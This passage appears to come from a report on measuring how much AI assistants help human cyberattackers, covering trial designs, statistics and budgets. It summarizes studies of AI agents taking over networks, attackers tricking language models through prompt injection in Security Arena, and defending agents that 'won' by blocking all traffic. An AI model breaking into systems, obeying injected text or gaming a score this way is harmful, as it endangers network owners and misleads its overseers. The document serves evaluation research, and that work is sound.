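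The measured gap also depends on how researchers arrange the matches. If every match puts an AI team against an unaided one, the gap is 12 points. If a coin toss decides whether each team gets AI, half of an AI team's opponents will also have it, so AI teams will average 3 points and unaided teams −3. The gap is then 6 points, which equals the number of flags that AI added. The measured effect of the same assistant could therefore differ by a factor of two between trials.

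Counting stolen flags instead of points would also give six in this example, but only because the assistant did not improve A's defense. Suppose it also helps A patch, so that B steals seven flags instead of 10. A now steals nine more flags than B, six because of its better attack and three because of its better defense. Researchers can separate the two effects by running all four kinds of match. The numbers in the last row assume that the effects add up.

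| Who has AI | Flags A steals | Flags B steals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 10 | 10 |
| Only A | 16 | 7 |
| Only B | 7 | 16 |
| Both teams | 13 | 13 |

Comparing the first two rows shows that AI adds six flags to A's attack and takes three from B's. Comparing the last two shows what AI adds to A's attack when the defender also has it. This is again six flags here, but might be much less in practice. A trial that only matched AI teams against unaided teams could not measure this second effect.

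A trial should therefore also record absolute measures, which do not depend on how well the opponent did, such as the time until a participant's first working exploit and the time until a working patch. If both teams get AI and each finds its first exploit in 40 minutes instead of 90, the improvement appears in the times but not in the score. Each team could attack a private copy of the service before it meets its opponent, so that copied exploits and already patched holes do not affect the time to the first exploit.

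The analysis has to include people who never succeed. Suppose three of five participants in a four-hour session find their first exploit after 40, 70 and 90 minutes, and the other two never find one. The average for the three is 67 minutes, but the median for all five is 90. If an assistant helped the other two succeed after 200 minutes each, the average among those who succeeded would rise to 120 minutes and make the assistant look harmful. The median would still be 90, and the share who succeeded would rise from 60% to 100%.

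Absolute measures need a task of the right difficulty. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 people, 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the group with only the internet completed the whole laboratory workflow. When so few people succeed, a trial would need about 435 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling from 5% to 10%.

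### Eighty-five decisive matches

The simplest trial against live opponents would have AI teams play unaided teams and count wins. If AI makes no difference and researchers assign it at random, AI teams should win half of the decisive matches. To detect a true win rate of p, the number of decisive matches needed is about

((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless assistant would produce a significant result about one time in 20. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true win rate is p. For a win rate of 65%, the formula gives 85 decisive matches.

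In Cyber Mayhem, 12 of 23 matches were draws. At that rate, a trial would need about 178 matches to produce 85 decisive ones. With two teams of four in each match and nobody playing twice, it would need 1,424 people.

| True win rate | Significance level | Decisive matches | All matches | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.05 | 29 | 61 | 488 |
| 65% | 0.05 | 85 | 178 | 1,424 |
| 65% | 0.005 | 145 | 304 | 2,432 |

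The last row uses the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims. For comparison, the RAND trial that Aguirre and colleagues reported had 157 participants. Only three of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had more than 1,000.

These figures are slightly too low because the formula is an approximation. An exact test would need about 90 decisive matches instead of 85. The draw rate is a bigger source of uncertainty because it comes from 15-minute matches between AI agents, and people playing for several hours might draw much less often.

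A trial of this size could give good evidence that the assistant helped, but only a rough estimate of how much. If AI teams won 65% of 85 decisive matches, the 95% interval would run from about 54% to 74%. A government could not tell from that result whether the assistant had given attackers a slight advantage or a large one.

Better scoring would allow a smaller trial. Balassone and colleagues calculated that if breaking in had earned the same points as the first flag in Cyber Mayhem, 15 of the 23 matches would have had a winner instead of 11. At that rate, a trial would need 131 matches and 1,048 people to produce 85 decisive matches.

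Scoring matches by margin of victory instead of just the winner would reduce the size of the trial further, because it distinguishes narrow wins from wide ones and few matches end in exact ties. Suppose team scores follow a bell curve, and AI raises the average enough for an AI team to beat an unaided one 65% of the time. That is an increase of about 0.54 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much teams normally differ. A trial could detect it with about 55 matches, or 440 people.

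The disadvantage is that the result then depends on the scoring rule's weights, such as how many minutes of downtime equal one flag. Real scores may also be far from a bell curve, especially where an early exploit earns points in every later round. A score without ties can still be imprecise. In a four-hour contest over one machine, luck can outweigh the benefit of an assistant that doubles a player's rate of recapture.

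### Opponents who are not participants

Much of the expense comes from recruiting two groups of people to compete against each other. If each participant faces a standard opponent instead, nobody's treatment affects anyone else, so each person can provide an independent result.

*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) reports a small example of this design. In it, 80 people with software or IT jobs defended a simulated cloud system against a program that learned as it played. In each of 40 rounds, the player chose one of six points to defend while the program chose one to attack. Half of the players saw only the payoffs and results, while the other half also saw forecasts that took the attacker's likely moves into account.

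The players with forecasts protected 85.9% of the data on average, compared with 85.3% for the others. The difference was not significant (95% interval −0.6 to 1.9 percentage points). With 40 people in each group, the study had 80% power only for differences of at least 0.63 standard deviations. Aref and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people per group.

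The study contains 3,200 rounds but only 80 people. More rounds would measure each person's skill more accurately, but they would not show how much other people differ. The program also chose at random less often as play went on, about 66% of the time in the first ten rounds and 8% in the last ten. An average over all 40 rounds therefore combines defense against a nearly random opponent with defense against a competent one.

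The score also could not vary much, because the attacker could compromise at most one point per round. If all six points had held the same amount of data, a player who never guessed right would have scored 83.3%, and one who guessed at random would have averaged 86.1%. A trial of break-ins could have the same problem if most of the score came from services that nobody attacked.

The participants also chose which of two job listings to accept, so the groups were not randomly assigned. Random assignment would have been easy to arrange. Building a realistic automated opponent is harder, because patching a server is much more complex than choosing one of six points.

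AI defenders can now do work closer to real network defense, and the set-ups that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested suggest how an organizer could adjust the difficulty. In one, a single agent guarded one machine on an important route through the network. In another, each machine had its own agent. In a third, one agent had full control of every machine and could apply the same protections everywhere. If a trial used a defender as strong as the best of these, attackers might never succeed, which would leave no successes to compare. Researchers would have to test several defenders against people before the trial, then keep the chosen model and its instructions fixed.

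An automated defender is also less realistic than a human one, and realism was the reason for adding an opponent. Participants may find a trick that works on this agent but not on people. The agent's behavior also varies from run to run, although this adds noise to both groups equally.

Another option is to have every attacker face every defender. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes Security Arena, a competition that did this with software attackers and defenders. The attackers wrote text meant to trick a language model into breaking the rules of its task, for example by giving a bad supplier a good audit score. Entrants submitted 21 attackers and 20 defenders, and the organizers added one of each. All of them ran on the same language model, and they fought 18,422 battles in the final scoring rounds, an average of about 40 per pairing.

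The attackers' success rates varied by 23.3 percentage points from best to worst, and the rates that defenders allowed varied by 26.5 points. An attacker that met only one defender could therefore have looked good or bad mainly because of which defender it met. When every attacker faces the same defenders, the differences between defenders largely cancel out.

The thousands of battles that crossing produces aren't independent results, however. Suppose a trial has 20 attackers with AI and 20 without, the attackers' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 40 points to each attempt. If each attacker faces one defender, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 13 points. It falls to 4.2 if they all face the same 20 defenders and to 3.3 if they face 200. Adding more defenders can't bring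 it below 3.2, because there are still only 40 attackers.

People could not play 20 long matches each without learning from them. Researchers could instead save each participant's exploits and patches and run every exploit against every patch, much as the Cyber Grand Challenge's referees could have done. This would leave out the part of the contest in which an attacker notices a patch and finds a way around it. Replays can also be inconsistent when the target is a language model. In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same model, and only 67% worked again.

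Running enough matches is no longer much of an obstacle for contests without people. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, covers 466 matches between AI agents. Such matches can help researchers choose machines and test scoring rules, but they can't measure how much an assistant helps a person.

### Getting more from each participant

If people do play each other, organizers can run many small contests at once instead of one large one. With 140 teams, they could run 70 two-team matches and get up to 70 independent results. Trickel and colleagues built software that creates a complete attack-defense contest in the cloud. In 2017 they had to run two full copies of iCTF at once after a login error gave many teams access to a second machine. Two-team matches would, however, lack the weak third teams and widely copied exploits found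 in a large contest.

Swapping sides can also remove error caused by the kind of hidden advantage that may have contributed to the 9–2 record between identical teams in Cyber Mayhem. If each pair of teams plays twice and the assistant moves from one team to the other, any fixed advantage of position or difference in skill helps the AI side once and hurts it once.

Swapping the assistant between teams takes time, and people remember what they learned. A team that has watched an assistant find a SQL injection may find the next one without help, which would make the assistant look less useful than it was. Using a new machine for the second match would reduce the problem but not remove it. Researchers could compare the first matches separately, since no team would have used the assistant before then.

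Repeated play goes further in the same direction. The 178 matches in the main example have places for 356 teams. If each team played six times, 60 teams, or 240 people, would be enough to fill them. The usual way to analyze such results is a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every team a strength and assumes that a team of strength a beats a team of strength b with probability

a ÷ (a + b)

An assistant that lets a team beat an equal opponent 65% of the time multiplies the team's strength by 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.86. If team A has a strength of 1.5 and team B has a strength of 1, A wins 60% of their decisive matches. A would win 74% with the assistant, while B would win 55% if it had the assistant instead. The model estimates the teams' strengths and the assistant's effect together, so researchers can use results from teams that never played each other.

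Counting people overstates the savings. Six matches by one team are not six independent results, so researchers would need to calculate the uncertainty by team. If the assistant helps some teams much more than others, researchers would have to test more teams to find out. The simple model also assumes that strength stays constant, but people improve and get tired. AI agents avoid this if each run starts without any memory of the last, which is how agents in the game-theory study, *Cybersecurity AI*, could replay the same two machines many times.

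Uneven matches also provide less information. If one team would normally beat another 90% of the time, an assistant of the same power raises that to 94% when the stronger team has it and lowers it to 83% when the weaker team does. If each team has the assistant equally often, the AI side wins only 56% of matches overall. Detecting the assistant's effect would take more than twice as many decisive matches as it would between equal teams, even with the right statistical model.

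Organizers could pair teams of similar skill, or randomize within blocks of similar people so that neither group gets most of the experts. Both methods need a good measure of skill. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* found a correlation of 0.344 between a skills test and progress in a hacking experiment. The square of that correlation is the share of the variation in progress that the test accounts for, roughly 12%. Blocking on that test would reduce the 175 people per group in the earlier example to about 155. Halving the number would require a correlation of about 0.7.

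That is still worth doing because a skills test costs little. But it takes up some people's time, and an overly strict test could exclude the novices a government most wants to study.

### A budget for one design

A realistic trial could recruit 310 people to attack, randomly give half of them an AI assistant, and hire 20 professionals as staff to defend. Each defender would face about 16 attackers, one a day in random order, half of them with AI. Each attacker and defender pair would have a private network, so attackers could affect one another only through what a defender learned. The main outcome could be the number of attack stages completed, with time to initial access and time until eviction recorded separately.

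Each participant would spend six hours on site, including one hour of training and four hours of attacking. The trial's size comes from the calculation above for a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, after blocking by skill. With that difference, if progress follows a bell curve, a participant with AI would do better than a randomly chosen unaided participant 58% of the time. This is a smaller effect than the 65% win rate in the match design.

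The rates in this budget are assumptions unless the text below gives a source.

| Item | Quantity and rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Designing, building and analyzing the trial | 29 person-months at $15,000 | $435,000 |
| Professional defenders | 310 four-hour sessions at $100 an hour | $124,000 |
| Pay for participants | 310 people at $300 | $93,000 |
| Staff during the sessions | 3 people for 16 days at $700 a day | $33,600 |
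| Recruitment and screening | 400 people at $50 | $20,000 |
| AI for half the participants | 155 people at $100 | $15,500 |
| Cloud machines | 310 sessions at $10 | $3,100 |
| **Total** | | **$724,200** |

Cloud machines are the cheapest item. Trickel and colleagues put the cost of the 317-team iCTF at about $3,500, or $11 per team for 24 hours, and estimated that a six-hour contest for 20 teams would cost less than $50, or $2.50 per team. Those are 2017 prices. The budget allows $10 per team per session, four times the figure for the smaller contest, to cover extra machines and detailed logs.

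Pay for participants could vary much more. GrammaTech's *Cyber Security Study Stage 3 Released*, a recruitment notice for a hacking study, offers a baseline payment of $150 plus $5 to $75 for each objective completed in one stage. Most objectives are expected to take 30 to 60 minutes. Participants in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* received only $10 for a study lasting about 24.5 hours, since they had already come to play in the contest. At that rate, paying 310 people would cost $3,100. But people who enter a contest to win might refuse to go without AI for $10, or might use it anyway.

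Any of these designs would need more participants if people in the control group secretly used AI. If a fifth of the control group used an assistant as good as the treatment group's, the measured difference would shrink by a fifth, and the trial would need about 243 people per group instead of 155. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they had considered restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty for people who admit to cheating. The budget assumes that a host institution lends a room and 20 laptops on which the organizers can block AI services.

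Some of the practitioners also suggested removing people who break the rules. But if struggling participants are the most likely to cheat, removing cheaters would leave an unusually strong control group, so it would be safer to keep them in and report the cheating separately.

Attackers will know whether they have AI, and those without it may try less hard. The organizers can at least avoid telling the defenders and the people who judge the logs which attackers have it. Defenders may still guess from an attacker's speed, so they should write down their guess after each session.

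Replacing the professionals with an AI defender would save about $113,000. Cyber Mayhem cost about $9 per agent per hour of play, so a four-hour session would cost about $36 instead of $400, though newer models may cost more or less. The saving is under a sixth of the budget, so human defenders are affordable if their reactions are an important part of what the trial is meant to measure. Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. Using 20 defenders would reduce that dependence, but the results would still apply only to defenders of about the same skill.

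Staff time for building the trial is by far the largest cost and the least certain. The estimate assumes three engineers for four months, a research lead for nine, a coordinator for six and a statistician for two. Reusing an existing network could save several months, but participants or their AI assistants might already have the answers. If building the trial took twice as long, the total would rise to about $1.16 million.

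Because so much of the cost is fixed, adding participants is relatively cheap. Doubling the number of participants would add about $289,000, or 40%, and reduce the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect from 0.3 to about 0.21 standard deviations. At the same rates, the match design with 1,424 people, no paid defenders and 24 people playing each day would cost about $1.15 million and take 60 days instead of 16.

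The extra time matters because the assistant may change during the trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. To rerun the trial on a new model, researchers would have to recruit new people. They could save some time by having AI agents play through the whole procedure first. At around $9 an hour per agent, 50 four-hour practice runs with one attacker and one defender would cost about $3,600. These runs could reveal a broken checker or an unintended way in before the first participant arrives.

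## What opposition reveals that undefended targets do not

Human defenders would take about a sixth of that budget, so they are worth hiring only if they reveal something that a cheaper test without them can't. The case for them is stronger now that the newest AI models can take over even a difficult undefended network.

The evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated network, modeled on that of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and, unlike in its earlier tests, did not deliberately include a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

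*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs but needed 42.6 hours and $429. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier network with a planted route, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

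The result shows that an AI agent can find a way through a fairly well-secured network without human help. It succeeded in all 12 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. All the runs used the same network, so more of them would not show how the model would do on a different one.

The models also had advantages. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, and a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than intended, though no login credentials. Because of that extra access, the test provides little evidence about whether they could break in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will separately test attacks that start outside and inside the network. However, the models had no internet access, and the institute considers the result "a floor,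 not a ceiling" on what they can do.

The test did not measure uplift, because no human attempted the network, with or without AI. Some news coverage contrasted the five months it took to build the test with the five hours of the fastest run, but as Thesis9 points out, that compares making a test with passing it. If professionals could take over Zero Energy unaided, AI might save them time without changing what they can achieve. If novices could never take it over unaided, AI might raise their success rate by close to 100 percentage points.

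Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. The test therefore could not show whether the models would escape notice or keep their access once somebody tried to remove them. Suppose a team had a 10% chance each hour of spotting the intruder and permanently removing it. A 15.4-hour run would then have about a 20% chance of finishing (0.9^15.4), and a 42.6-hour run about a 1% chance. Two models that succeed every time against a network without defenders could therefore have very different chances against a defended one. This assumes that the models are equally easy to spot, but a faster model might well be easier to spot.

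A defender can also create new openings. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' study of simulated networks, a defending agent changed the passwords across a company's network but left the factory login on its monitoring system unchanged. That system recorded the agent's commands, including a new administrator password. The attacking agent logged in, read the password and took control of the network's accounts. It could not have done this in a test without a defender.

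Opposition could increase the uplift from AI. When people without AI nearly always succeed against an undefended target, AI can add little to their success rate, but it could add much more when a defender usually stops them.

### Giving AI to one side, both or neither

Researchers could run matches between one human attacker and one human defender on a private network, randomly assigning each match to one of the four conditions from the flag-stealing example. An attack would succeed if the attacker gained full administrator control within the time limit. The success rates here are invented.

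| Who has AI | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 20% |
| Attackers only | 50% |
| Defenders only | 10% |
| Both sides | 25% |

Against unaided defenders, AI raises the attackers' success rate by 30 percentage points. Against defenders who also have AI, it raises the rate by only 15. Giving AI to defenders lowers the attackers' success rate by 10 points if the attackers have no AI and by 25 if they do. The interaction is the difference between the attackers' two gains:

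(25 − 10) − (50 − 20) = −15 points

When defenders have AI, attackers therefore gain half as many percentage points from their own. But AI multiplies the attackers' success rate by 2.5 whether or not defenders have it, so there is no interaction when the effect is measured as a ratio. Researchers who picked the measure after seeing the data could report either that defensive AI reduces the benefit of offensive AI or that it doesn't. They should choose the measure in advance and publish all four success rates.

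A government worried about misuse needs to know how much more an attacker could do to today's victims with the model than without it. For victims without AI, this is the difference between "attackers only" and "neither side", a gain of 30 points. For victims with AI, it is the difference between "both sides" and "defenders only", a gain of 15. If 40% of victims had AI and attackers chose victims at random, the average gain would be 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 15 = 24 points. Attackers who could identify and target victims without AI would gain the full 30.

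If the question is whether to release one more model, the control group might need some AI too. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attackers already combine ready-made attack software with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Researchers should compare the new model with the tools criminals already have, because a control group with only a search engine would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

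A different comparison, between "both sides" and "neither side", shows how AI changes the balance between attack and defense. Here the attackers' success rate rises from 20% to 25%, so they gain slightly when everyone has AI. A victim without AI still faces a much larger increase, from 20% to 50%, when only the attacker has it. The smaller shift is also harder to detect. With 100 independent matches in each condition, the 95% interval would run from about 17 to 43 points for the 30-point gain and from about −7 to 17 points for the 5-point gain.

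Published studies of AI agents don't include these comparisons. In every Cyber Mayhem match, AI agents played both sides without human players. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared AI defenders with no defenders, which shows how much an AI defender helps an undefended network but not how much AI helps a human defender.

Researchers would also have to check that defenders kept the network usable. On the 30-machine network in that study, the most successful defending agents protected every flag by blocking so much traffic that nobody could reach any of the servers. Counting only successful attacks would have made this a perfect defense, even though an attack-defense checker would have marked every service as down.

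*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If a contest gives a defending agent more freedom than real defenders have, by letting it change any setting without permission, the result will probably be too favorable to defense. Organizers could require approval for risky changes, with a realistic delay, and deduct points for downtime.

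The two sides also need separate computers. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments, both agents ran on the same machine, and the attacker found the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. Counting this as a success would have credited the AI for the organizers' mistake.

### The argument for abandoning puzzles

In December 2025, a third paper titled *Cybersecurity AI* from Alias Robotics, which makes the CAI agent software, argued that evaluators should replace puzzles with attack-defense contests. The paper covers five puzzle contests that CAI entered that year. CAI solved 19 of 20 challenges in one and won $50,000 in another by capturing 41 of 45 flags.

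The company argues that when several agents come close to a full score, a puzzle contest mostly measures their speed and computing budget. In attack-defense, players must keep services running, adapt their patches and divide their attention under pressure, abilities it considers "uniquely human—for now". It would keep puzzles mainly as regression tests, which check that a new version of a system hasn't got worse.

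The first step is partly right, as the 16 full scores at BSidesSF show, but the paper overstates it. It describes 95% of puzzle challenges as effectively solved, although CAI left 27% unsolved in one contest. In another, CAI had captured 30 of 77 flags when the company stopped it after three hours. The paper also claims that CAI took 64 minutes to reach a score that took human teams over 24 hours. According to its own account of that contest, NeuroGrid, the 24-hour time was a rival AI team's.

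There is less evidence for the second step. All five contests consisted of puzzles, so they could not show how people and agents compare in attack-defense. The paper's evidence on that comes from the matches by Balassone and colleagues, in which no people played. Claude also finished ahead of several student teams at each of the collegiate contests, which counts against the idea that defending a network is uniquely human.

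The company also has a commercial interest in the change, because it runs its own attack-defense benchmark and sells subscriptions to its alias1 model, which the paper promotes at length.

Alias Robotics' later claims about defense are poorly supported. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* advertises "total attack prevention" in "multiple military-grade configurations". Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues observed this in one military scenario, which they ran once with each of two defending models. One defender put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls, and watched a part of the network that the attacker never reached. The attacker failed anyway, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

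The study of the simulated company network also had too few runs to separate the defender's effect from ordinary variation. The reported 45% reduction in captured machines compares six in the defended run with 11 in the attacker's better undefended run. In the other undefended run, during which some workstations crashed, the attacker also captured six.

People who are not selling an agent offer better support for adding defenders. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's work, Ghanem (2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of puzzles. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, the institute predicted that targets without defenses would stop distinguishing between the strongest models. It planned to add active monitoring and real-time response to its tests.

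Evaluators still have reason to use fixed targets, which can separate strong models if they are hard enough. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category. Tests on fixed targets are also easier to repeat, and their results don't depend on the skill of a particular defender. Evaluators could use them to measure whether a model can find a way in, then use defended networks to measure whether it can stay there.

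### How a contest differs from a crime

Even a well-designed trial would take place under conditions that real attackers rarely face. Some of these conditions probably make AI look more useful than it would be in a crime, and others probably make it look less useful.

Planted flaws probably raise measured uplift. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which AI models scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine leading models scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. The test's own report is inconsistent, since it also says Mythos understood the second flaw well enough to exploit it. The Zero Energy result suggests newer models depend less on planted flaws. The difference between planted and previously unseen flaws may also matter little for ordinary crime, because the National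 Cyber Security Centre says the AI-assisted attacks it has seen exploit no new weaknesses.

Attackers in an attack-defense contest can study their own copy of the target in private, which probably raises uplift as well. An agent can read far more code in an afternoon than a person can, and can make thousands of failed attempts on the copy without alerting anyone. Criminals can do the same with software that anyone can download, but not with a system that only the victim has. Researchers could measure the effect by giving a copy to a random half of the attackers in each group.

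Defenders in a contest know that an attack is coming, which probably lowers uplift. They watch more closely than a company's staff would on an ordinary night, so they catch attacks that would otherwise succeed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave their defenders a 30-minute head start in the larger simulations, and in the military scenario one defender used it to set up firewall rules before the attacker arrived. Alert defenders could instead raise uplift if the target is so easy that unaided attackers would nearly always succeed against inattentive ones. Organizers could make surprise possible by giving defenders several days of routine work and starting the attack at an unannounced time.

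Noisy attacks usually carry no lasting penalty in a contest, which probably raises uplift. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacking agent to be stealthy, but in one run it set off the defender's alarms with 6,192 password guesses. A criminal who did that might lose access to the victim for good, along with the servers used for the attack.

Counting only undetected successes could greatly change the measured benefit of AI. Suppose attackers succeed in 50 of 100 attempts with AI and 20 of 100 without it, but a defender had already spotted them in 25 of the successes with AI and 5 of those without. AI then raises the overall success rate by 30 percentage points, but raises the rate of undetected success by only 10, from 15% to 25%. A trial should report both figures, since many real victims have nobody watching and attackers don't need to be stealthy there.

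Short games could bias the result in either direction. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a four-hour session would have recorded 12 failures instead of 12 successes. A short trial could miss most of what an agent can do. But agents also struggle with long tasks. In sessions of more than eight hours, the agents in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' study lost previously found passwords when the software condensed their records, and they searched the same machines again. People without AI might also catch up given weeks instead of hours.

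The effect of removing the fear of arrest is also unknown. A trial measures whether people can carry out an attack, not whether they would dare to. AI might make crime feel safer by doing the work people fear getting wrong, or riskier because the model's provider may keep logs and report its users.

Suppose ten people are willing to attack, each makes two attempts a year, and 20% of attempts succeed, giving four successful attacks a year. If AI raises the success rate to 50%, as in the four-condition example, the number rises to ten. If AI also makes attacks easy enough that each person makes ten attempts a year, it rises to 50. If half of those people then give up because they fear the provider's logs, it falls to 25. The trial would measure only the rise in the success rate from 20% to 50%. The National Cyber Security Centre emphasizes speed, scale, persistence and lower costs in its account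 of recent attacks, which suggests that much of the real increase may come from more attempts.
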